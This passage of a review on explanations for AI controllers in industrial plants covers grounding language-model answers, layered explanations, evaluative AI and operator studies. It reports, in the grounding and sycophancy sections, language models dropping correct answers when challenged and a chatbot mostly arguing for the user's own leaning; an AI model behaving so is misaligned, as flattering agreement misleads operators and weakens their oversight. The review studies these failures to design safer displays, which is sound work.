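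A reactor testbed at Texas A&M University, described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is a clearer example. It uses electric heaters in place of a reactor core. Its assistant, based on GPT-4o, receives the sensor readings and a computer model's forecast as text and has to interpret them without separate calculation tools.

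In the test, the testbed was idle and its heaters were at about 27 °C. The question was what would happen if the operator raised the power, and the forecast put the heaters at about 90 °C. The assistant quoted the temperatures correctly but treated the forecast as the temperature the heaters should already have reached, and concluded that they were "not operating at the required power level". An operator who believed this might look for a heater fault that didn't exist.

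Lim and colleagues rate the assistant's guidance highly. They say it recommended 5% steps with 30-second holds, but the answer they print recommends only a gradual adjustment. Those details may come from another run, but the printed example doesn't support the rating.

Grounding can reduce these errors by drawing every statement in an answer from a specific item in the diagnostic model that a program can look up. In the Argonne demonstration, GPT-4 did best when it repeated PRO-AID's stored diagnosis, and worse when it had to interpret statistics. The testbed assistant had to interpret everything. These examples fit the idea that language models are safer at reporting results than at working them out, although a few printed answers aren't enough to establish it.

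A designer could go further and have PRO-AID generate its reasoning as well as the result, for example "R6 fails but doesn't use TC 116, so a fault in TC 116 alone can't explain it". The language model would only select and rephrase such statements, and the display would show the originals next to its answer. Another program could check the names and numbers, but that check would have passed the testbed answer because its numbers were right. To catch the error, the system would also have to label each forecast with the power level it assumes and reject comparisons with readings at a different level.

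Grounding doesn't make the underlying model correct. In the testbed example, the assistant accurately reported a forecast of 5.33 kW of heating power, but the true figure was 5.00 kW. Similarly, an answer based on a knowledge graph can accurately reflect a gate that is wrong.

### Where a correction goes

Most of these prototypes let operators ask far more than they can correct.

| System | What people can change | What the change reaches |
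|---|---|---|
| MPC Elucidator | Limits on process variables | The controller's next calculation, but not its readings or process model |
| PRO-AID with GPT-4 | The conversation | Later answers, if the operator saves the exchange |
| Knowledge graph | The graph, which experts can edit outside the chat | Every later answer that uses the edited part |
| TalkToAgent | The action or strategy to simulate | The simulation, but not the trained controller |
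| Reactor testbed assistant | The question | The answer |

Dave and colleagues describe data flowing from PRO-AID to GPT-4, but not back. If an operator objects that TC 117 is working properly, PRO-AID will still diagnose a fault in it. GPT-4 might nevertheless agree with the operator, since language models sometimes abandon correct answers when challenged. The operator would then believe that the diagnosis had changed.

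PRO-AID's method could accommodate corrections, because an operator's measurement can add another equation. At the storage tank, the dipstick and the transmitter should give the same level. If the dipstick shows 5 m and the transmitter shows 3 m, this equation fails, which points to a fault in one of the two instruments, whether or not there is a leak.

A second dipstick measurement would test for the leak. Suppose the tank has a floor area of 10 m² and the metered inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.1 m³ per minute. Without a leak, the level should rise by 0.1 m in ten minutes. If the dipstick then shows 5.1 m, the flows account for the rise, and the diagnostic program has grounds to drop the leak hypothesis and diagnose a faulty transmitter instead.

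The language model would turn the operator's message into these entries, and the diagnostic program would do the rest. The operator should see each entry before the program uses it, in case the language model has recorded the wrong tank or the wrong number.

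## Experiments on short explanations that expand on request

A system that answers questions about a diagnosis helps only operators who think of a question, so the information on the screen before anyone asks matters as much as the answers. Researchers have tested some features of short explanations that expand on request, mostly on members of the public doing short tasks.

### What the first layer should contain

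Users may read only the first layer of an explanation. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users often skipped long texts and read only the first sentence. It recommends layered explanations for people who are tired or short of time, for example during busy shifts. But a first layer can be too brief. Of the eight people who used an AI system to score sleep recordings in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), six preferred explanations with medium detail, two preferred detailed ones and none preferred brief ones.

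The first layer of an AI controller's explanation should at least give the diagnosis, the planned action and its timing, the controller's confidence, and what will happen if the diagnosis is wrong. It should also name the weakest evidence the diagnosis depends on, because an operator can check it.

Other facts have to fit in the same few lines, so the designer needs a way to rank them. Consequence should count for more than probability. Suppose the controller assigns a 90% probability to a leak in the storage tank, and an overflow would cost 20 times as much as running empty. The overflow risk then scores 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the risk of running empty scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The overflow warning should therefore come first, even though the controller rates an overflow as unlikely. Urgency comes next, because a warning about the next 20 minutes is more useful now than one about tonight.

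The last criterion is how far a fact differs from what the operator expects. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) tested an explanation that contrasted last night's heavy snow with a normal trip to show why a journey would take 20 minutes longer than usual. Participants found it sufficient and useful, which suggests that such contrasts suit urgent situations. Across all scenarios, though, they rated complete explanations highest. A controller also can't detect what an operator expects. It could use the tank's normal behaviour instead, but that wouldn't account for this operator having just walked past dry ground.

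### Requests that open the next layer

*MetaExplainer* (2025) includes a checklist of reasons for wanting an explanation, such as to learn why the AI did not decide differently, what it would have done if something had been different, what it will do next, or what the person missed when it surprised them. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, separates "why not" questions from "how to be that" questions, which are about what would have to change to get another result. At the tank, the operator could use a "how to be that" question to learn which check could overturn the leak diagnosis. An operator who may want to contest the diagnosis also needs to ask how sure the controller is and where its data come from.

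Here is how the layers might look for the tank, with illustrative figures. The operator would see this without asking:

> There is probably a leak (90%). The inlet valve will open further in 2 minutes.
> If there is no leak, the tank will overflow about 20 minutes later.
> The evidence is the reading from one level transmitter, and a fault in it would look the same as a leak.

Each request would open a short answer, and a further request would open the data behind it.

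| Request | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|
| Why a leak? | The level reading is falling by 7.5 cm a minute, but the metered inflow and outflow are equal. | The level and flow readings for the past hour |
| Why not a faulty transmitter? | It would produce the same readings, but leaks have been more common at this plant. | The maintenance records, with 18 leaks and 2 transmitter faults |
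| How sure? | 90%, based only on past faults. A ground inspection that finds no leak would lower this to 50%. | The calculation, including how often inspections miss leaks |
| From which source? | One transmitter, last calibrated 14 months ago. It reads 3.0 m. | The calibration history, and a level of 5.0 m calculated from the flow meters alone |
| What if the valve stays as it is? | If there is a leak, the tank will be empty in 40 minutes. If not, the level will stay the same. | Both forecasts, minute by minute, with their assumptions |

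The "what if" answer may be the most useful here. Leaving the valve alone for ten minutes is fairly safe whether or not the tank is leaking, and a dipstick measurement takes about one minute.

### Where progressive disclosure came from

Software designers have long used progressive disclosure, which hides advanced controls until the user needs them. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) applied the idea to explanations after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up weights for 600 words. One version showed only the overall rating on a meter, and the other also coloured each word to show its effect on the rating.

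In the first study, 74 people used both versions online. Beforehand, they expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred each version. Thirteen called the colours distracting, although scores on a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

Some people also preferred the plain meter because they misunderstood it. About a quarter of those who chose it believed it took the context of their writing into account, when both versions used the same word weights. The colours revealed mistakes that users could not see from the meter alone. One participant expressed their most negative thought with the word "isolated", which the program had marked as unimportant.

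Springer and Whittaker suggest that hiding such errors at first may help users form a simple working idea of the system. That may be reasonable for a program that rates diary entries, but in a plant the hidden error could be the one the operator needs to correct.

The second study was a set of interviews with 12 students. Half saw the coloured words as they typed, and half had to press a button to see them after they finished writing. Several wanted to see only the most emotional words. Four thought the colours contradicted the meter, for example when most of the coloured words were green but the overall rating was slightly negative. A single strongly negative word can outweigh several mildly positive ones, but the display didn't make that obvious. A layered explanation at the tank could cause the same confusion if the second layer listed four normal readings and one abnormal one without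 showing how much each counted.

Springer and Whittaker got the idea for their design from a student who pressed the button, saw the coloured words and wanted to press it again for more. The first press would show a sentence on how the program works, the second the few most influential words, and later presses the remaining words and information about the data and the model. They based this proposal on the interviews and did not test it against a display that shows everything at once.

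### Explaining the usual case and then the exception

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, tested another way to divide an explanation. They explained an AI system's house price predictions with a short list of factors, each multiplied by a feature of the house. Houses under 2,500 square feet had one set of factors. For larger houses, the explanation kept that set and showed what to add:

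factor for a large house = usual factor + addition

For example, each thousand square feet added $95,000 to the price of a smaller house. For a larger house, the explanation raised this figure by $120,000, to $215,000 per thousand square feet. The training method penalised such additions, so the explanation changed as few factors as possible.

In the main experiment, 160 people each saw one type of explanation and tried to predict the AI's price for 30 houses. The explanation gave the usual factors with additions, a single set of factors for all houses, two unrelated sets, or a new set for every house.

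People who had learned from the additions or from the single set took about 47 seconds per prediction, compared with 56 seconds for the others. But without an explanation in view, the predictions of those who had learned from the single set were off by $270,000 on average, compared with about $173,000 for the other three groups. The additions therefore made people as fast as the single set did, without the loss of understanding. Compared with two unrelated sets, they made people faster but did not improve their understanding.

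The results support describing an unusual situation as a change from the usual one. At the tank, this might read "normal transfer, except that the level is falling while the flows are equal". The results don't show whether people would ask for the additions, because the additions appeared automatically for large houses. Participants also had to predict what the AI would say, but did not have to judge whether it was right. They were a selected group, since another 336 people failed the screening questions that tested whether they could use the explanation.

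### Looking up details alone and in groups

In *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), participants had to ask for most of the explanation. It described an Austrian system, never put into service, that would have scored job-seekers' chances of finding work. The explanation consisted of 36 paper sheets, each with one question and its answer, at three levels of detail. Participants started with four top-level sheets and a list of all the questions, and could request any other sheet. None of the 43 participants had technical knowledge of AI. Twelve worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups.

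Participants then answered four questions about a fictional job-seeker. Those working alone got about 3.2 right on average, and those in groups about 2.2. People working alone had five more minutes for the questions, which may explain part of the gap. They also requested at least as many sheets as whole groups did, and often read through an entire category, but many missed having someone to discuss the system with.

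One question required an estimate of the job-seeker's chances. A group of training counsellors and managers tried to calculate it but got stuck, because the top-level sheet gave only rough weights and the exact ones were a level below. One member couldn't see why the rough and exact weights differed, and the group settled for a guess. An operator could have the same trouble if the first layer of an explanation shortened "90%, based only on past faults" to "leak likely".

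Two groups of mostly unemployed people, whom such a system would score, had the most trouble. Some stopped trying, and one said they were too stupid for the task. Readers of a layered explanation have to find the right detail themselves, and these readers needed more help with that than the sheets gave them.

### Explanations on request and always-on explanations

In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) compared explanations that were always visible with ones that were sometimes hidden. Forty-four people watched 30-second first-person videos and imagined being the person whose view they saw. After each video, a simulated smartwatch recommended an action on a digital device, and they accepted or dismissed the recommendation. Everyone did ten trials in each of four conditions: no explanation, free text, a structured explanation and an adaptive one. The structured explanation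 used icons and a few words to show the wearer's goal, activity, location and the object in use. The adaptive version showed the same content automatically when the AI's confidence was low, and otherwise hid it behind a button.

| Compared with no explanation | Extra time to respond | Understanding (7-point scale) | Satisfaction with the recommendations (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, always on | 4.6 s | +1.1 | +0.5 |
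| Structured, always on | 1.9 s | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Structured, adaptive | 2.7 s | +0.8 | No significant gain |

All three explanations improved people's ratings of their own understanding but slowed them down. The adaptive version saved no time over the always-on structured one, although it hid the explanation for half of the recommendations. People were also less satisfied with the recommendations when they came with the adaptive version. Thirty of the 44 complained about the extra effort, such as having to press another button. Yet 28 wanted more control over the length of explanations. Many people therefore seem to want a choice of length but dislike the effort of choosing.

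The always-on structured version also raised acceptance of recommendations by about 7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted the right ones, so the increase could be an improvement or over-reliance.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) mainly measured whether people made correct decisions. Members of the public answered science questions (30 people per condition), and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions (20 per condition). Participants received an AI's advice on all 30 problems. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some always saw an explanation supporting the AI's advice, while others saw one only when their trust was 4 or lower.

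When trust was low, the selective explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and raised accuracy by 10% to 19% compared with no explanations. Always showing explanations helped less and made the doctors less accurate overall. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw every explanation also saw many misleading ones and stopped trusting the explanations.

Participants in the smartwatch study were more satisfied with always-on explanations, while those in the trust study were more accurate with selective ones. Accuracy matters more in a control room. But the computer decided when to show the selective explanations in the trust study, so that study doesn't show that people would have requested them at the right moments.

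### When nobody asks for more

The main objection to layered explanations is that people may not ask for more detail when they most need it, and a short first layer can hide the error. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this by accident. In the online study, 283 people predicted whether students would drop out of university. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. As an attention check, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

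In every one of those cases, the AI had agreed with the person's first choice. Over the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well and put it in the easiest task. Still, the text was already on the screen, and people would probably read less of it if they had to press a button to see it.

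At the tank, this would be most dangerous when the operator and the controller make the same mistake. An operator who dealt with a leak at a neighbouring tank last month may see "probable leak" and agree without asking which instrument the diagnosis depends on.

Schmude and colleagues' study illustrates how unread detail can affect a decision. Three members of one group turned against the employment system. One of them had read that it favoured men over women and counted caring duties only against women, and used this to persuade others. Another group read mainly about the data and paid little attention to the weights, and three of its members switched to supporting the system. They also wanted to agree with each other and, being retired, had little at stake, so the unread sheets only partly explain the switch.

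Time pressure may make the problem worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far 28 participants in a pathology experiment moved their estimates towards an AI's advice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. People with more clinical experience relied on the AI less. These figures measure reliance, not requests for detail, but someone who accepts advice more readily has less reason to question it.

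Showing everything to everyone wouldn't solve this, because explanations can also lead people to accept wrong decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which over 1,500 participants were more likely to accept an AI's decisions, right or wrong, when they came with explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also increased reliance on the AI, and much of the increase came from trials where the AI was wrong. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

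### Showing doubt and prompting the operator

One reply to the objection is to show the AI's uncertainty in the first layer, so the operator doesn't have to ask for it. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people rejected more bad recommendations when the display included the AI's uncertainty. But the stated uncertainty has to reflect how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared a language model's confidence in 27 recommendations with human ratings of how likely they were to be correct. The model's stated confidence had no significant correlation with the ratings (0.17). A measure that also checked whether the model gave similar answers when asked repeatedly correlated more strongly (0.56).

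A controller that is wrongly 99% sure of a leak will show almost no doubt, so the first layer should also name the evidence, such as "one level transmitter", which remains true however confident the controller is. It should also show any unresolved objection, such as "operator reports dry ground, 14:10", so that the next shift can see the disagreement without opening the second layer. The support for these two additions is indirect and comes mainly from the E-meter users who had a higher opinion of the program when they couldn't see its mistakes.

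The other response is to prompt the operator when the stakes are high. Srinivasan and Thomason tested prompts based on the user's trust in the AI. The doctors in their study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was above 8, the AI gave one or two reasons why its own answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. On the science questions, a ten-second pause before people could answer also reduced over-reliance.

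These results are evidence against EASA's suggestion that trusting operators may need less detail. They also suggest that prompts should be rare, because always giving reasons for doubt helped less. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people did worse with constant reasons for doubt than with none.

This method would be hard to copy in a plant. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it accurately enough from behaviour alone. Operators also seldom learn the right answer within a minute. A controller could instead base its prompts on the consequences of an action, which it can calculate. At the tank, it would ask the operator to confirm the level before opening the valve, because opening it would lead to an overflow if the less likely cause were the real one. The trust experiments make this approach plausible, but they did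 not test it. The operator also has time to pause at the tank, whereas ten seconds could be too long on a power grid.

### From short tasks to control rooms

Most participants in these experiments judged one recommendation at a time, with no other alarms to deal with and little to lose from a mistake. Operators know their plant far better than a member of the public does, so they might notice a suspicious short explanation that the public would accept. But they might also stop expanding the explanations after hundreds of correct leak warnings, and then miss a false one. A session of 30 or 40 trials can't show whether that happens over months.

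An experiment for control rooms could adapt the fact-checking task in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). In that task, the AI's advice is sometimes wrong and its certainty varies. People either use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research, and the explanation disappears when time runs out. A plant version would give some operators the full explanation and others a short one that expands on request. During a busy period, a drifting transmitter would then lead the AI to diagnose a leak that isn't there. The experiment would measure how many operators challenged this diagnosis before the tank overflowed, and how many wrongly challenged the diagnosis of a real leak.

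Plants that already use layered displays could collect simpler evidence by logging which layers operators open. If operators rarely opened the source of a diagnosis that later proved wrong, that source should move to the first layer.

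## Experiments on letting people test their own hypothesis

In most experiments on short explanations, the AI gives an answer and people decide whether to accept it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) instead proposes "evaluative AI", in which a person raises a hypothesis and the system gives evidence for and against it. The system may narrow down the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one.

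Miller compares two imaginary friends. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what someone is thinking of doing, then gives them reasons for and against it. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

### Judging the machine or the situation

Miller argues that a recommendation changes the question people ask. A doctor working alone asks which disease would explain the symptoms, but once an AI has named one, the doctor also has to judge whether the AI's reasoning is sound. At the storage tank, an operator who reads "probable leak" may first ask how reliable the controller is. If it was right last month, the operator may never ask what else could make the level reading fall.

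Ordinary explanations don't solve this, because they justify the recommendation. Even the answer to a "why not" question explains only why the alternative is worse. An operator who suspects that the transmitter is faulty also needs to know what evidence supports that suspicion.

The proposal draws on research into how experts decide. In a 2003 study cited by Miller, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on one option did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This favours a tool for testing a hunch over one that lists every possibility.

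Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. He intends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, when there is time to explore.

### Points for and against a leak

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) puts the proposal into practice with weight of evidence, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Because the weights are logarithms, people can add them for independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying likelihood ratios.

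For the tank, base-10 logarithms multiplied by 10 give a convenient scale in points. Suppose the operator proposes a leak, and the only alternative is a drifting transmitter. The figures are illustrative.

| Evidence | Probability if leaking | Probability if drifting | Points for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 18 leaks and 2 transmitter faults on record | | | +9.5 |
| The level reading falls while the metered flows are equal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
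| A technician finds no leak | 0.1 | 0.9 | −9.5 |
| The last calibration was 14 months ago | 0.3 | 0.6 | −3.0 |
| Total | | | −3.0 |

A total of −3 means odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% probability of a leak. The zero for the falling level shows at a glance that the reading that raised the alarm is not evidence for a leak over drift.

If the operator switches to the drifting transmitter hypothesis, the same points appear, but those for and against are swapped. Switching is more informative when there is a third hypothesis, such as an open drain valve. Dry ground counts against a leak, but it may not help the operator choose between a drifting transmitter and an open valve. A second dipstick measurement would help, because of those two, only an open valve lowers the real level.

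Le and colleagues also multiply each weight by an importance factor, which a person can set to zero for irrelevant evidence. If the operator knows that a technician calibrated the transmitter last week but forgot to log it, they could set the factor for the calibration line to zero. The total would return to 0, which corresponds to a 50% probability. This lets the operator challenge the assessment by correcting one piece of evidence, but an operator attached to a hunch could dismiss all the evidence against it the same way.

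*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the list of weights with an argument graph. The operator could then attach the unlogged calibration to the evidence it undermines, so the next shift would see why that evidence no longer counts. This is a position paper with no experiment, and it leaves open whether existing scoring rules would keep the ranking of hypotheses stable when the evidence changes slightly.

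In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a skin cancer display that shows which features of an image count for and against any of seven diagnoses, but they tested only its accuracy. The skin cancer prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) also lets users correct the evidence, and colours confirmed and unconfirmed evidence differently. A plant display could use colour in the same way to distinguish a dipstick measurement from an unchecked reading.

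### Two experiments that disagree

In *Towards the New XAI*, 302 members of the public judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw no prediction but could look up the evidence for and against each price range.

Participants divided 100% probability among the three ranges. The researchers graded these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

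| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence without the prediction | Evidence on every price range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People made better decisions when they saw evidence on every price range than when they saw a recommendation. Over-reliance was about 21 percentage points lower, under-reliance was about 7 points higher, and the time they took did not differ significantly. In a smaller experiment where 95 people explained their choices in writing, those with evidence on every range used the AI's evidence more often than the other groups did.

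*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a different result. In its experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and education, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evaluative AI group could use two buttons to see the evidence for and against a high income.

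| Group | Brier score | Time per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 s |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 s |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 s |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 s |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 s |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant. The evaluative AI group was about 10 seconds slower than people with no AI or only a recommendation, but no slower than the other groups given evidence. The extra time seems to come from the evidence, whether or not a recommendation comes with it.

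The written comments also fit poorly with Miller's argument. When describing how they decided, people without AI mentioned 3.1 of the stranger's characteristics on average, while the evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6. If removing the recommendation had made people think harder about the situation, the gap should have been smaller.

### What could explain the clash

The most important difference may be how often the AI was wrong, because relying less on an AI helps only if it makes enough mistakes. Le and colleagues chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, whereas the AI in Kornowicz's experiment was wrong about 5 of the 20 strangers.

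We can roughly calculate how much this could matter if we assume that the over-reliance and under-reliance in the house experiment would stay the same at any level of AI accuracy. A decision counts as good if the person follows a correct prediction or departs from a wrong one.

| AI's accuracy | Good decisions with a recommendation | Good decisions with evidence on every hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
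| 50% | 54% | 61% |
| 75% | 68% | 68% |
| 95% | 79% | 74% |

The advantage disappears at 75%, the accuracy of Kornowicz's AI. It probably disappears sooner in practice, because someone who rejects a wrong price range can pick another wrong one.

If an overflow at the tank is again treated as 20 times as bad as running empty, the recommendation would be the better choice only if the controller were right at least about 98% of the time. Letting people test their own hypothesis therefore makes most sense for diagnoses that are often wrong or that lead to dangerous actions.

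Kornowicz's income experiment could also have missed a small benefit. With only four estimates per person, scores varied so much that a difference between two groups had a standard error of about 0.02, roughly the size of the improvement in Brier score that Le and colleagues found. But the evaluative AI group had the worst average score, so there is no sign of a missed benefit.

Only 63% of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence for both sides every time, but hiding it behind buttons probably isn't the main reason the group did not do significantly better than people without AI. People who always saw the evidence did not do significantly better either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, about two-thirds of participants likewise opened all the evidence. When they used it, they relied less on the AI and were more confident in their decisions. Their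 evidence was a set of documents they could check the AI's claim against, while Kornowicz's participants saw how much each characteristic had raised or lowered the AI's own estimate.

Evidence from the same AI can repeat its mistakes. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price. Every participant chose medium, but the actual price was high. Weights calculated from maintenance records that left out open drain valves would mislead an operator in the same way.

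Neither experiment tested professionals, so they provide little evidence about expertise. The approach may also have been better suited to sorting houses into three price ranges using six facts than to answering a yes-or-no question using 20. With only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so there is less to explore.

Effort may matter too. Kornowicz suggests that some people did not think the evidence was worth their time. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A plant display could list the quickest check next to each piece of evidence, such as a one-minute dipstick measurement next to the level reading.

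### Making people wait for the answer

A milder measure is to keep the recommendation but get people to think before they see it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which doctors already use in checklists and diagnostic time-outs. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 people, who had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictured meals and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

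The researchers tried three forcing designs. People pressed a button to see the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
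| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, they still did far worse than people without AI. Forcing did not improve results over all meals combined, probably because people also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that choosing before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than pressing a button to see it or waiting for it to appear.

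Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The audience that preferred Prudence might also have liked her approach less after working with it for an hour.

The benefit also depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who do, forcing raised the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong, from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. *AI Watchdog* reports a similar pattern in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions (n = 373). Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who get less enjoyment from thinking. Miller objects that forcing only makes Bluster pause, since the explanation still covers just the recommended option.

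### The same accuracy with different errors

A later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), addresses null results such as Kornowicz's. In it, 290 people decided whether a given theme was present among 16 words, some of which were misleading. The AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

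Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two situations apart from how much evidence they demand before saying yes:

sensitivity = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose one operator recognises 80% of real leaks and reports a leak in 20% of cases without one. Another recognises 90% and reports a leak in 35% of cases without one. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.7, but their thresholds are 0 and −0.45. The second operator needs less evidence to conclude that there is a leak, and would cause more overflows at the tank.

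Recommendations lowered people's threshold by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Exploring evidence without a recommendation did not significantly change it. Participants with more knowledge of the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect the threshold.

This shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", isn't necessarily harmful. People without AI had a threshold of about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say yes, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. For a toxic leak, a lower threshold could be an improvement. The finding shows that the kind of errors people make can change even when their accuracy doesn't, so plants have good reason to count missed leaks and false alarms separately.

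Another risk is that a language model supplying the evidence may mostly support the hypothesis an operator asks it to test, such as a drifting transmitter. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, a chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Calculating the weights for every hypothesis before the operator names one would prevent this bias, provided the language model then reports all of them.

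### When the controller has only seconds

Evaluative AI poorly suits decisions that a controller must make within seconds. People took about 50 seconds to weigh evidence in both the income and the word experiments, even without alarms to distract them. Miller accepts that Bluster can be useful when time is limited. A controller that acts on its own also can't withhold its answer for long, because an operator who sees the inlet valve open can guess that the controller has diagnosed a leak.

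Time pressure also makes early recommendations riskier. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people solve logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. Under time pressure, those who saw the AI's advice before deciding were faster than the other groups but over-relied on it more. This did not happen without time pressure. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, behaviour changed little after the researchers removed a timer, so operators may keep accepting advice too quickly once an emergency is over.

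Defenders of the approach can reply that operators can start weighing evidence before the alarm sounds. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested continuous support for pilots choosing where to divert, and found that pilots decided faster when they had both this support and recommendations. Miller also argues that ruling out unlikely options can save time, and cites a 2013 study in which people who could explore their options visually made faster and more accurate decisions.

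These are good arguments for showing evidence early, but they don't support withholding the controller's answer in an emergency, because the pilots were fastest when they received a recommendation as well as the evidence.

The controller could instead take a holding action that is safe under all the likely hypotheses while the operator tests them. At the tank, it could leave the valve alone for ten minutes. A power grid may have no such action, and the controller may have to disconnect a line before anyone has read the evidence. The operator could still use that evidence to test the diagnosis before reconnecting the line.

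## Studies of professional operators in simulators and at work

Most participants in the experiments on explanations and evidence were members of the public. Professional operators are harder to study because few have time to spare and researchers cannot safely give them a faulty controller on a live system. Most of the evidence about them therefore comes from simulators and from watching them at work.

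### Air traffic controllers watching two agents

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. It builds AI agents that could eventually propose clearances, which instruct an aircraft to change its heading or level. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two of these agents run a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew up with the help of controllers. The other, Falcon, uses an optimisation algorithm to search for safe and efficient routes.

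When a controller selects an aircraft, the display circles the other aircraft that the agent treats as relevant. An aircraft is relevant if it limits the selected aircraft's plan because the two could lose separation, which means being less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. A list in the corner shows the agent's recent clearances, and Falcon's display also shows its planned routes.

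The circles show part of the agent's assessment, its forecast of which aircraft could get too close to each other. Controllers make the same judgement all day, so they can compare the agent's forecast with their own. Without the circles, they would see only the clearance and have to guess which aircraft had prompted it.

In one session, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers objected that the faster aircraft was gaining by only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that rate, two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart would take 25 minutes to reach the 5-mile minimum. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another. A developer could address this, for instance, by making the rule depend on how soon the aircraft would lose separation.

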